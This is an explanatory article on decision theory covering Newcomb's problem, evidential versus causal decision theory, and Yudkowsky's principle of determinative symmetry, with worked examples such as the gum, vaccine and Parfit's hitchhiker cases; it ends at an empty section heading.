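# Determinative symmetry: the match between what shapes a decision and what the decision shapes

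## Newcomb's problem and the two standard theories of choice

Determinative symmetry is a principle in decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. An agent's deliberation satisfies the principle when everything she believes her choice determines also helps determine that choice, through what she knows. The choice may be a single action or a decision-type, meaning the sort of choice she makes on a given decision, given the agent she is, whether or not she has made it yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the principle in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), a manuscript about choices that someone else has already predicted. The best-known such puzzle is Newcomb's problem, on which the two standard theories of rational choice give opposite answers.

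### The two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. A player faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only box B or both boxes. A predictor whose forecasts of such choices have almost always been right has already forecast hers. If it expected her to take only box B, it put the million inside. If it expected her to take both, it left box B empty. The predictor has since left, and the player knows all of this except what it forecast.

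| | Million in box B | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for taking one box starts from the predictor's record. Nearly everyone who took only box B left with a million, and nearly everyone who took both left with a thousand. Wolfgang Schwarz calculates the expected payoffs in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. Suppose the player is 95% confident in the forecast and values money in proportion to its amount. Taking one box gives her a 95% chance of the million, which is worth 950,000 on average. Taking both gives her a 5% chance of 1,001,000 and a 95% chance of 1,000, which is worth 51,000 on average. If the predictor's accuracy is p, taking one box has the higher average payoff whenever 1,000,000p is greater than 1,001,000(1 − p) + 1,000p. This holds whenever p is above 0.5005, so the predictor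 only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

The case for taking both boxes is the dominance argument. The million is either in box B or not, and nothing the player does now can change that. Taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is not, so she gains $1,000 either way. The general principle is that if you prefer one act to another given that X is true, and also given that X is false, and your act cannot affect whether X is true, then you should prefer the first act. Schwarz adds a friend who has seen inside the box and wants the player to do well. Whatever the friend saw, she would advise taking both. The player can work out that advice without hearing it, so it seems odd for her to do anything else.

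Dominance reasoning requires states of the world that are independent of the acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows why with a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. She reasons that studying is wasted effort if she is going to pass and also if she is going to fail, so she should not study. Her reasoning fails because studying makes passing more likely, which means that passing and failing are not independent of her choice.

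Independence, however, can be causal or probabilistic, and the contents of box B are independent of the choice only in the causal sense. The choice comes too late to affect the contents, but learning that the player took one box makes it far more likely that the million was there. A one-boxer can insist on probabilistic independence and redraw the table with "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong" as its columns. Taking both boxes then pays $1,000 in the first column and $1,001,000 in the second, while taking only box B pays $1,000,000 in the first and nothing in the second. Neither act is better in both columns, so the dominance argument no longer applies.

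People have never agreed on how to answer Newcomb's problem. Martin Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, included Nozick's survey of readers' letters about an earlier column. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Newcomb would also take one box, according to Benford (2010), who wrote several papers with him. Philosophers are more likely to favor taking both. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on a hundred topics for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. Among those who responded to this question, 39% favored taking both boxes and 31% favored taking one, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. Among specialists in decision theory, 73% favored both and 21% favored one.

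Two-boxers concede that one-boxers usually end up richer but deny that this makes them more rational. Not all two-boxers rely on dominance. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells offer counterexamples to the causal dominance principle, then defend taking both boxes based on how rational choice connects to guidance and to the value an act would actually have.

### Good news and good effects

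The two answers rest on two general rules. Under both, an agent should weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the act with the highest total, but the rules differ on which probability to use.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act whose performance would be the best news. If u(o) is the value, or utility, that the agent sets on an outcome o, and p(o | a) is the probability of that outcome given that she performs act a, then she should pick the act that maximises

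EU(a) = Σ u(o) p(o | a),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. Schwarz's sums above are an instance of this formula, and EDT therefore takes one box.

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected causal consequences. Its formula is

EU(a) = Σ u(o) p(o | do(a)),

where "do(a)" means that somebody reaches in from outside and sets the act to a, instead of merely finding out that a has occurred.

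Causal diagrams make this difference exact. A diagram consists of variables and arrows, and each arrow runs from a cause to something it directly affects. Each variable also has a rule that gives its probabilities for any values of its direct causes. Yudkowsky illustrates the method, which he takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with the example of a pavement. The season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, these affect whether the pavement is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery. Someone who sees a wet pavement should think rain more likely, but someone who wets it by emptying a bucket over it should not. Pearl treats the bucket as an intervention, which deletes every arrow leading into "wet", sets "wet" to true, and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged. The probability of rain stays the same, while the probability of slipperiness, which is downstream of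 "wet", changes. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, describes the same operation with equations. Each variable has an equation that computes it from its causes, and an intervention replaces one of these equations with a constant.

In the usual diagram of Newcomb's problem, the player's state of mind before the game is a common cause. Arrows run from it to her choice and to the forecast, which in turn determines the contents of box B. Someone who merely learns of her choice can infer her state of mind, and from that what the box is likely to contain. An intervention on the choice cuts the arrow leading into it, so the choice no longer provides evidence about the box. The million then has the same probability, q, whichever act the intervention sets. For a causal agent, taking one box is worth 1,000,000q and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so she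 takes both whatever the value of q.

CDT has other formulations. In a 1978 paper that shaped much of the dispute, Allan Gibbard and William Harper used the probabilities of statements of the form "if I were to do a, then o would happen". They reserved the word "utility" for totals calculated this way and called the evidential total "value", or news value. David Lewis and Brian Skyrms instead built the causal facts into the states of the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these versions make equivalent recommendations in cases that meet their background assumptions, and they agree on Newcomb's problem.

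The evidential rule can have strange results even for someone happy to take one box. In an exercise by Schwarz, the predictor threatens to reveal what is in the box unless the player pays £100,000. An evidential agent pays to avoid this free information. She foresees that once she knows the contents she will take both boxes, since her choice will no longer be evidence about the million. Looking and then taking both is evidence that the box is empty, so its expected value is about 51,000 on the earlier figures. Paying to stay ignorant and then taking one box has an expected value of about 850,000.

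### Chewing gum

If Newcomb's problem were the only test, a reader who feels sure about taking one box could adopt EDT and stop there. The trouble comes from a family of cases in which the evidential rule seems plainly wrong. Yudkowsky's version concerns chewing gum. A first study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of fifty, against 10% of people who do not. On that evidence anyone would give up gum. Then a second study finds that most chewers carry a gene, CGTA, and sorts the deaths accordingly:

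| | Chew gum | Do not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Gene present | 89% die | 99% die |
| Gene absent | 8% die | 11% die |

Within each row, chewers do better. Laboratory tests show why: chewing gum produces saliva that kills the bacteria responsible for the abscesses. The gene makes its carriers highly susceptible, and it also gives them a taste for gum, which protects them a little. Chewers die more often because more of them have the gene. (The figures of the two studies do not quite fit together, since no mixture of 89% and 8% can come to 90%, but nothing in the argument turns on this.)

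A worked example shows how the two rules part. Suppose that half the population chews gum, and that 95% of chewers and 5% of abstainers carry the gene. An agent who applies the evidential formula directly first revises her estimate of her own genes in the light of her choice:

p(death | chew) = Σ p(gene status | chew) p(death | gene status, chew).

This gives a risk of about 85% if she chews and about 15% if she abstains, so she doesn't chew. The causal formula replaces p(gene status | chew) with p(gene status), because intervening on chewing cuts the arrow from the gene to chewing. Half the population carries the gene, so her risk is 48.5% if she chews and 55% if she does not. Changing the share of carriers changes both figures, but chewing always gives the lower risk, by between three and ten percentage points.

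Most theorists side with the causal agent here. Abstaining would give her good news about her genes without changing them, and she would lose the gum's protection. A friend might be alarmed to hear that she had decided to chew, but would still be wrong to advise against it. This puzzle is known as Solomon's problem, after Gibbard and Harper's variant in which King Solomon wonders whether to send for another man's wife. In a more common variant, a gene causes both smoking and cancer. Yudkowsky prefers the gum version because smoking really does cause cancer, and readers find that hard to set aside. Sjölander uses the smoking case as a teaching example because it seems relatively uncontroversial, and counts Newcomb's problem among the most disputed in the field.

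Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence", which Ellery Eells developed in the 1980s. An agent with the gene feels a desire for gum. Once she notices the desire, she already has evidence of the gene, and chewing gives her no more. The only remaining consideration is that gum protects her, so she chews. For agents who cannot identify their own desires, Eells used a tentative decision as the evidence, which the agent takes into account when she reconsiders. This reply may well solve the gum problem for EDT. But Eells held that the same reasoning leads an evidential agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to chew the gum and take one box.

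### Nozick's challenge

Nozick saw this difficulty from the start. One of his cases, which he retold in Gardner's column, concerns a man who does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for that disease also inclines people towards scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a professional baseball player, whether or not he has the gene. Suppose he chooses baseball anyway, because he thinks an academic career would make it likely that he will die young. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". The son's choice is evidence about whether he has the gene, but it cannot affect who his father is, which was settled decades ago.

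Nozick had once held that dominance applies only where the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, a view that lets one-boxers reject the dominance argument. He gave it up because of cases like the son's, where dominance gives the right answer even though the states are not probabilistically independent of the acts. He concluded that the use of dominance depends instead on whether the act influences the state and, with some unease, favoured taking both boxes.

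He then asked one-boxers what difference between the cases justifies following dominance in the inheritance cases but not in Newcomb's. Gibbard and Harper thought there was none, and remarked in passing that the two problems have the same structure. Nozick was more careful. He wrote that someone who cannot name a difference does not lose the argument, because whoever presses the parallel must also explain why one case is so clear and the other is not.

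Yudkowsky thinks the question is insightful and that later writers have often overlooked it. He offers an answer on behalf of people who would take one box and chew the gum. In his answer, the two problems differ in what an agent's outcome can depend on.

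## What an outcome may depend on: acts, decision-types and ways of thinking

A decision problem must specify the procedure that determines each agent's outcome. Yudkowsky calls this procedure the problem's mechanism. It computes the outcome step by step, and may use facts about the world, store values for later steps and flip coins. It may also use facts about the agent, perhaps only what she has already done, or perhaps her genes or how she makes decisions.

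In Newcomb's problem, the outcome depends on the player's decision-type, the sort of choice she makes. She must face this decision at some point in the problem, past or future. Some analyses separate the decision from the act, so that a player could decide on one box and then take both. Yudkowsky rejects this in a footnote, with a story about a rabbi who avoided a red light by driving through a petrol station. The rabbi thought this acceptable as long as he meant to buy petrol when he turned in and changed his mind afterwards. Such a manoeuvre would not fool Newcomb's predictor. The decision includes everything the player controls, so a player who resolves to take one box and then reaches for both was a two-boxer all along. If a seizure makes her do something she did not decide to do, the seizure counts as a random step after the decision.

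### Newcomb's problem as a mechanism

Suppose the predictor makes its forecast at 7am and the player chooses at 8am. If she is the type who takes only box B, the predictor puts the million in it at 7am, and otherwise it leaves the box empty. At 8am the same decision-type determines which boxes she takes. Neither step uses her name, age, genes or the reasoning behind her choice. Yudkowsky calls a problem decision-determined if its mechanism uses nothing about the agent except her decision-type.

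A problem can be decision-determined even if the predictor is imperfect. Suppose that at 7am the predictor has a 90% chance of getting either type right. A one-boxer then faces a lottery with a 90% chance of $1,000,000 and a 10% chance of nothing, worth $900,000 on average. A two-boxer has a 90% chance of $1,000 and a 10% chance of $1,001,000, worth $101,000 on average. Two one-boxers may receive different sums, but the problem is still decision-determined because they faced the same lottery. Every decision-determined problem has a list of decision-types and their lotteries that is the same for all agents. The decision-type maximiser, an agent whom Yudkowsky constructs and names Gloria, chooses the type with the best lottery.

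Changing when box B is filled can give a different class of problem. In a puzzle that Yudkowsky takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the predictor may wait until the player has chosen and fill box B just before she opens it. If she knows that it will wait, every decision theory recommends taking only box B. The box's contents then depend on the choice she has actually made. Yudkowsky calls a problem action-determined if its outcome depends on nothing about the agent except her act.

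Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined. Wherever the mechanism refers to the boxes she took at 8am, one can substitute "the sort of choice she makes at 8am". Her decision-type is the sort of act she ends up performing, so both phrases pick out the same boxes and the payoffs stay the same. The reverse translation fails for the original problem, because at 7am she has not yet acted. Replacing her decision-type with her brain state at 7am would not help, since a brain state is not an act. A mechanism that used brain states might also treat two players differently when they would choose alike.

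A causal decision theorist might object that this is too broad, since holding people to account for what they have done sounds fairer than holding them to account for what someone thinks they will do. Yudkowsky grants the appeal of this objection, but points out that his definition admits only decisions that the agent definitely faces. The same choices therefore settle the outcome in both classes of problem, and the mechanism needs no further information about her. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, mention a case that violates this restriction. A mind reader gives $1,000,000 to people who she expects would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If they never play Newcomb's problem, no choice they actually make affects whether they get the money. Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on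 her behaviour in the problem at hand.

Computer scientists draw a similar distinction in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The program's policy is the rule that gives its act, or the probability of each act, in each situation. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), researchers usually assume that the environment does not depend on the policy. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues instead let rewards, and the way one situation leads to the next, depend directly on the policy in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. The policy then has the role that the decision-type has at 7am.

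### Genes and vaccines

The gum problem is neither action-determined nor decision-determined. Its mechanism first determines whether the agent has the gene, then whether she chews gum, and then her risk of death, which depends on both. Two people who both abstain have the same decision-type, but face different lotteries if only one has the gene.

This is the difference that Nozick asked one-boxers to identify. In both problems, something that happened before the choice largely fixes how well the agent will do. In Newcomb's problem, that earlier event depends on what she is going to choose. In the gum problem, the gene influences her choice, but whether she has the gene doesn't depend on anything about her choice. The same holds for the son who wonders which man was his father. A causal decision theorist can accept all this and still deny that it matters, because he sees the player's decision-type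 at 7am as another background fact that she can no longer change, much like a gene.

An evidential theorist could reply that the gum statistics also pair each choice with a lottery, since most chewers die young and most abstainers do not. Yudkowsky has an example that shows why such a record is not enough. People choose between two vaccines, A and B, each with side effects. Nearly everyone has chosen A and been ill for a week. A few have chosen B, and all of them were ill for a month. But the length of the illness depends on a person's genotype:

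| | Vaccine A | Vaccine B |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype G<sub>A</sub> | Ill for a week | Ill for a month |
| Genotype G<sub>B</sub> | Ill for a week | Ill for a day |

By coincidence, everyone who ever tried B had genotype G<sub>A</sub>. People who made the same choice have always had the same outcome, even though outcomes also depend on genotype. Nobody is foolish to avoid B while the coincidence is unknown. Once people know the table and their own genotypes, those with G<sub>B</sub> are foolish to choose A and those with G<sub>A</sub> are right to, although both groups are ill for a week if they do. Identical outcomes in the record therefore do not make a problem decision-determined. They are not necessary either, since one-boxers who face a 90% accurate predictor get different outcomes in a decision-determined problem.

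The player in Newcomb's problem has little to go on except the predictor's record, and a predictor could achieve that record by testing people for a gene that inclines them to take one box. The problem would then have the same structure as the gum problem, and the argument for chewing gum would support taking both boxes. The usual statement of the problem rules this out by stipulating that the predictor forecasts the choice itself. A real player would have to work out which method the predictor used, and she could not do that from a long run of correct forecasts alone.

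### Predictors who care how people think

Gibbard and Harper drew a different lesson from the wealth of one-boxers. They argued that if someone predicts behaviour well and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Yudkowsky turns this into an exchange between causal decision theorists and the followers of some theory Q, who take only box B. The followers of Q ask why the causal theorists are poorer. The causal theorists answer that the predictor has chosen to punish rational people, and that they could just as easily imagine one who punishes followers of Q.

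For example, a predictor could examine an agent called Quenya at 7am, then leave box B empty if she follows theory Q and put $1,000,000 in it if she follows any other theory. Her choice doesn't affect the contents, so she has no reason to leave the $1,000 behind. The same is true for every other agent, so everyone takes both boxes. Followers of Q get $1,000 and all others get $1,001,000. The problem is algorithm-dependent because the contents of box B depend on the theory the agent uses to decide.

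Newcomb's predictor rewards anyone it predicts will take only box B, whatever their reason. It would give the million to a follower of Q, and also to someone who took only box B because "B" came first in some list. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the predictor punishes two-boxers, not rational agents. This answers the charge that the predictor discriminates between theories, but it does not show that taking one box is rational, because a causal theorist thinks that rationality requires taking both.

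Yudkowsky gives a harsher example of algorithm-dependence, the Alphabetical Box. A superintelligence offers a parent box A, which holds $1,000, and box B, which holds $2,000. It will kill her daughter unless she picks box A, and picks it because it comes first in the alphabet. If she picks it because she thinks that will save her daughter, she has weighed the consequences, and the superintelligence, which can monitor her thoughts, will kill the girl. A parent able to rewrite her own decision procedure could save her daughter by adding an exception for this one occasion. Because the problem rewards one way of thinking whatever choice it leads to, Yudkowsky does not count a bad result against the agent or infer that choosing alphabetically is more rational than weighing consequences.

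By this standard, Nozick's version of Newcomb's problem is algorithm-dependent too. Yudkowsky points out that, in a footnote to Nozick's 1969 paper, the predictor leaves box B empty if it expects the player to decide by flipping a coin. A player who takes only box B because of a coin flip therefore gets nothing, while one who reasons her way to the same act gets the million. Yudkowsky amends the problem so that the predictor is equally reliable however people decide, either because the player has no coin or because the predictor can foresee how it will land.

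How one classifies the footnote depends on what one counts as a choice. In the formal model of *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), an agent chooses a policy π₀, which gives a probability to each act. Other parts of the world, called dependants, have policies of their own that are functions of hers:

π<sub>j</sub> = F<sub>j</sub>(π₀).

If F<sub>j</sub> returns π₀ unchanged, dependant j is in effect a copy of the agent. The model does not distinguish exact copies from agents who merely act as she does, so it cannot represent a predictor who cares how she reasons. It can represent the case in Nozick's footnote, though, if the predictor is a dependant that fills box B only when π₀ gives probability 1 to taking that box alone. A player who tosses a fair coin has chosen a policy that gives each act probability one half, so she finds the box empty. If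 tossing a coin is itself one of the options, the contents of the box depend only on what she chose, but for Yudkowsky the options are the two acts, so the contents depend on how she chose.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Someone might accept these distinctions and still doubt that real problems ever depend on anything but past acts. The counterexample Yudkowsky finds most persuasive involves no superintelligence. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines a man whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver and promises her a large reward if she takes him home, where he keeps his money. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", which means he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he knows that he will not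 pay. The driver can tell, and she leaves him in the desert, where he is worse off than if he had been trustworthy.

In Yudkowsky's version, the driver is as selfish as the traveller. The rescue costs her $20 in food and petrol, and the reward is $100. If she thinks he will pay with probability q, she expects to gain 100q − 20 dollars, so she should stop for anyone she thinks is more than 20% likely to pay. She need not disapprove of broken promises, since she cares only about whether she will be paid.

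How the driver judges the traveller determines what the outcome depends on. If she looks up his reputation, it depends on his past acts, and a causal agent can do well by keeping promises now so that people will trust him later. Yudkowsky describes how to tell this apart from dependence on the decision-type. Suppose Newcomb's predictor is right 90% of the time, whatever a player has done before. Someone takes one box for five rounds and both boxes in the sixth. A predictor who went by reputation would have filled box B in the sixth round, but with this predictor there is a 90% chance that the box is empty, regardless of the first five rounds.

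A blush resembles this second kind of predictor because it can reveal what the traveller is going to do this time. But it is an imperfect guide, since people who reason differently may blush more or less easily, and some expect to pay and then do not. The outcome therefore depends partly on the decision-type and partly on the traveller's way of thinking and his beliefs about himself. Yudkowsky calls this "decision-contamination". He defines Gloria only for purely decision-determined problems, so her definition does not cover this case unless the driver is an ideal predictor.

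Parfit closes part of the gap with an assumption. He considers the objection that the traveller could decide to keep his promise, since that decision would get him home, and replies that nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. If the traveller can make the decision, he must have stopped believing that he is never self-denying. Parfit then assumes that he would not have stopped believing this unless it had become false. On that assumption, no traveller sincerely but mistakenly believes he will keep his promise, so a driver who can read a traveller's beliefs can also read his decision-type.

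Even so, a strict reading of Yudkowsky's definition excludes the hitchhiker case, however well the driver predicts, because the definition admits only decisions that the agent definitely faces. The traveller decides whether to pay only after the rescue. If the driver leaves him in the desert, he never faces that decision, although his fate depended on how he would have made it. One remedy is to replace the single decision with a policy, which assigns an act to everything the agent might observe. Yudkowsky and Soares do this in the version of their theory they prefer. Every traveller then has a policy about paying, even if he never gets the chance to apply it.

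The driver's judgement can matter even if she is not very perceptive. Yudkowsky and Soares set the reward at $1,000 and the value of survival at $1,000,000. Suppose the driver rescues a proportion r of the travellers who would pay and s of those who would not. If death counts as zero, the first group averages $999,000r and the second averages $1,000,000s. Those who would pay do better whenever r − s is greater than 0.001r. An advantage of more than a tenth of a percentage point is therefore always enough, and Yudkowsky and Soares's driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. In the article *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, too, it is enough for the driver to be fairly good at reading faces. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) makes the same point about an artificial agent whose programmers can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them.

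Yudkowsky goes further and denies that there is any threshold. He argues that if other people's treatment of an agent depends on her disposition by as little as 0.0001, causal decision theory already gets her expected payoff slightly wrong. Often this will not change what she should do. In the desert case, when rescue is likely anyway, a 0.0001 difference in the chance of rescue is worth $100, which does not justify paying $1,000. But the error can slightly change the answer when she is choosing an amount, such as how much money to put into each of several plans. A threshold would make sense if taking dispositions into account did harm elsewhere, but he sees no such harm, since it does not change her choices in action-determined problems.

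This widens the range of problems on which causal decision theory goes wrong, but Gloria does not have an advantage in all of them. In a contaminated problem, the best-paid agent may be one who deceives herself. Yudkowsky concedes that a traveller might do best if he sincerely expected to pay and then failed to, because he would be rescued and keep the $100. If many people were like this, a sensible driver would disregard what travellers believe about themselves and look for better evidence of what they will do.

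## How a decision comes to be shaped by everything it shapes

In a purely decision-determined problem, an agent gains nothing by deceiving herself, because her beliefs about herself play no part in the mechanism. Yudkowsky constructs Gloria, the decision-type maximiser, for these problems and assumes that she knows the mechanism fully and correctly. She ranks the lotteries by expected utility, using her own utility function. Whenever she faces the problem, she makes the decision that corresponds to the best lottery, breaking ties between types alphabetically.

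When Newcomb's predictor is right 90% of the time, Gloria compares an expected $900,000 for the type of agent who takes only box B with an expected $101,000 for the type who takes both boxes. She concludes, "I will therefore be an agent of the type who takes only B," and at 8am she takes only box B.

Gloria never supposes that taking one box puts money in it. Yudkowsky imagines a causal agent, Randy, who watches her and shouts that she would be a thousand dollars richer if she took both. When she ignores him, he concludes that she wrongly believes her act physically affects the box. Randy would need that belief to take one box himself, so he assumes she has it too. Yudkowsky calls this mistake "causalagentomorphism". Gloria could be a short computer program that reads a description of the problem from a small file, and then nobody would be tempted to think she reasons like Randy.

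Gloria is just as puzzled by Randy. She asks whether he realises that his decision-type influenced the contents of box B. He does, but he cannot see why that matters. It is decisive for Gloria because she chooses by comparing decision-types. They agree about how the predictor works and what each type of player tends to win, but disagree about which of these facts should guide a choice.

### The loop through accurate belief

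Yudkowsky shows that the things a decision influences routinely influence the decision too, using an example that involves no predictor.

At 7:00:00 on Monday morning, Randy must press either a brown button or an orange one. The brown button trips a lever that delivers $1,000, and the orange button pops a balloon that releases $10,000, which reaches him at 7:00:05. The $10,000 cannot cause him to press the orange button, because it arrives five seconds after he presses it. Thinking it could would repeat the confusion about "final causes" that Yudkowsky attributes to Aristotle, in which a future goal causes the steps that lead to it.

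But Randy's belief that the orange button releases $10,000 already exists at 7:00:00. It is a pattern of firing neurons, and it can affect what his hand does just as any other physical cause can. If the belief is accurate, then what he presses depends on what the button would do. In this sense the future payoff influences his present choice through his knowledge of it, without anything traveling back in time. If Randy learned about the buttons by inspecting them, for example, their construction explains both his belief and the money he later receives.

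Now suppose Randy is also due to receive a $1,000,000 bank deposit on Wednesday, but that pressing the orange button cancels it.

| | Paid on Monday | Paid on Wednesday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown button | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Orange button | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |

If Randy knows about the deposit and takes it into account, he presses the brown button. Yudkowsky describes two ways he might go wrong. He might not know about the deposit, or he might know but for some strange reason leave it out of his deliberations. Either way he compares $10,000 with $1,000, presses the orange button, and ends up with $10,000 instead of $1,001,000. Only some of the effects of his action influenced his choice, though all of them determine what he gets.

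Leaving out an effect does not always lead to the wrong choice. Among the effects that Randy counts, the orange button is ahead by $9,000, so the omission makes him choose wrongly only if the deposit is larger than that. With a deposit of $5,000, the brown button would bring him $6,000 in total and the orange button $10,000. He would be right to press the orange button, although he would have overestimated its advantage.

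Gloria's loop in Newcomb's problem has the same structure, except that it passes through her decision-type:

1. Her decision-type influences whether the predictor fills box B.
2. She knows that it does, because she knows how the predictor works.
3. This knowledge influences her deliberation, and she decides to take only box B.
4. Because she decides this way, she is the type who takes only box B, which is the type that the predictor responded to at 7am.

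The last step treats Gloria's decision-type as a timeless fact about her, one that holds at 7am as well as at 8am. She doesn't have to know what she will decide before she decides it, so the loop doesn't make her reasoning circular. She only has to know what happens to each type of player, just as Randy only has to know what each button would do. She can work out both lotteries without knowing which type she is, then settle which type she is by comparing them.

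### The principle stated

Gloria and a well-informed Randy share a property that Yudkowsky calls determinative symmetry. He defines it for problems whose outcome depends on some feature X of the agent, such as her action or decision-type. It requires that, during deliberation, "every facet of the problem (which we believe) X determines, helps determine X". In other words, if you think your choice affects something, you should consider that effect when you choose.

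The words in brackets make this a condition on what an agent does with her beliefs, whether or not they are true. This fits awkwardly with the button example, where Yudkowsky says that Randy's symmetry breaks even if he has never heard of the deposit. By the definition, an ignorant Randy satisfies the condition, since he considers every effect he believes in. Only a Randy who knows about the deposit and disregards it violates the condition. The loop therefore requires the agent to have accurate and complete beliefs about what her choice determines, and to use them. Yudkowsky assumes that Gloria has such beliefs, so that any failure of symmetry in a well-informed agent must come from the way she deliberates.

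"Helps determine" should also be read broadly, because someone can weigh a consideration without it changing the result. For example, Randy correctly takes a $5,000 deposit into account and still presses the orange button. He satisfies the principle because he counted the deposit and would have pressed the brown button if the deposit had been large enough.

A causal agent satisfies the principle on every action-determined problem, as long as she considers all the effects she knows of. In these problems, everything that X determines is an effect of her action, and causal decision theory requires her to weigh those effects.

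### The link that a causal agent leaves out

In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent knows everything Gloria knows. The agent accepts that the predictor responds to her decision-type, and that 90% of players of each type get the treatment the predictor intended for them. She is like the version of Randy who knows about the deposit but does not consider it.

She leaves out the link from her decision-type to the contents of box B, so she uses the same probability q that the box is full to evaluate both acts. If she expects to take both boxes, she puts q at 10% and values taking one box at $100,000 and taking both at $101,000. Her figure for taking both matches Gloria's, but her figure for taking one is $800,000 lower. If she expects to take one box, she puts q at 90%, and the values become $900,000 and $901,000. Her figure for taking one now matches Gloria's, but her figure for taking both is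 $800,000 higher. Either way, she gets the right average only for the type she expects to be, and she finds that taking both is better by $1,000.

Yudkowsky relates this to action-determined problems, the class that suits causal decision theory. The mechanism in such a problem cannot include a step like the predictor's at 7am, which depends on a choice the agent has yet to make. A causal agent's deliberations have a matching gap, because she has to treat such a step as a fixed fact about herself rather than as something that depends on her choice.

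A side bet shows how this can cost her money even if taking both boxes is rational. Suppose the predictor has never been wrong and has filled box B for 63 of the last 100 players. There are now three buttons: one for box B alone, one for both boxes, and one that takes both boxes and also bets $100 that box B is full, at odds that return $500. A causal agent with no opinion about her own choice might put the chance of a full box at 63%. She would then expect the bet to gain her $215 on average, so she presses the third button. But that button takes both boxes, so the predictor has left box B empty and she loses her $100. Yudkowsky concludes that a causal agent has to know her own decision in advance to choose wisely. A causal theorist can accept this advice, turn down the bet and still take both boxes, so the example does not refute two-boxing.

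She can also deny that she has violated the principle. Her act determines whether she gets the $1,000 in box A, which she takes into account, but it determines nothing about box B. She may say that Randy's case is different because pressing the orange button cancels his deposit, and any causal theorist would tell him to count it. If X is her act, she is as symmetric as Gloria.

Yudkowsky's definition rules out this reply only because it requires X to be the feature the outcome depends on. In Newcomb's problem the outcome depends on the decision-type, so X cannot be the act. A causal theorist would say that a rational agent should care about what her acts cause, regardless of what the outcome depends on. The principle therefore identifies exactly what the causal theorist leaves out, but she needs a further reason to think that leaving it out is a mistake.

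### How much dependence it takes

The omitted link is worth $800,000 when the predictor is 90% accurate, and less when it is less accurate. Let r be the probability that box B is full for players who take one box, and s the probability that it is full for players who take both. Being the type who takes one box then raises a player's expected winnings by

1,000,000(r − s) − 1,000.

The first term represents the link that the causal agent omits, and the second is the $1,000 in box A. If the predictor is right about each type with probability p, then r = p and s = 1 − p, so r − s = 2p − 1. The gain is positive when p is above 0.5005, the same threshold that the evidential formula gives.

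| Predictor's accuracy | Average for taking one box | Average for taking both | Better type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | Both, by $1,000 |
| 50.01% | $500,100 | $500,900 | Both, by $800 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 | Tie |
| 51% | $510,000 | $491,000 | One box, by $19,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 | One box, by $799,000 |

A good record is not enough, because the difference between r and s is what counts. Yudkowsky points out in a footnote that if every player took only box B, a predictor could get a perfect record by always filling it. Suppose 99% of players take only box B and the predictor always fills it. The predictor will be right 99% of the time, but r and s are both 1, so a player's type makes no difference to whether the box is filled. Gloria, who knows the mechanism, would take both boxes and collect $1,001,000.

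These figures also test Yudkowsky's claim that causal decision theory miscalculates even when the dependence is as slight as 0.0001. A predictor that does 0.0001 better than chance is 50.01% accurate, which makes the link between type and box worth $200. A causal agent thinks that taking both boxes is better by $1,000 and Gloria thinks that it is better by $800, so each of them takes both. Gloria still satisfies the principle, because she counted the link and found it too small to change her choice.

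Any dependence changes the calculation, but the choice in the standard problem changes only when the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. That threshold depends on the amounts of money in the boxes. If box A holds k dollars instead of $1,000, taking one box is better whenever 1,000,000(r − s) is greater than k. With a predictor that is 50.01% accurate, Gloria would take only box B if box A held less than $200. For any accuracy above 50%, a small enough sum in box A would make her and a causal agent choose differently. This supports Yudkowsky's refusal to name a general threshold, although each problem has a definite accuracy below which the two agents act alike.

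The dependence can also favour taking both boxes. A predictor that is right only 10% of the time fills box B for 10% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers. Taking both boxes is then worth $901,000 on average, and taking one is worth $100,000. A causal agent takes both boxes, as Gloria does, but underestimates the advantage of doing so by $800,000.

This arithmetic shows how far the causal agent's figures are from the averages for each type of player, but it does not prove that she has calculated wrongly. She could answer that those averages describe different groups of people, and that her question was how much more money she would have if she also took the second box.

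### Why the symmetry runs one way

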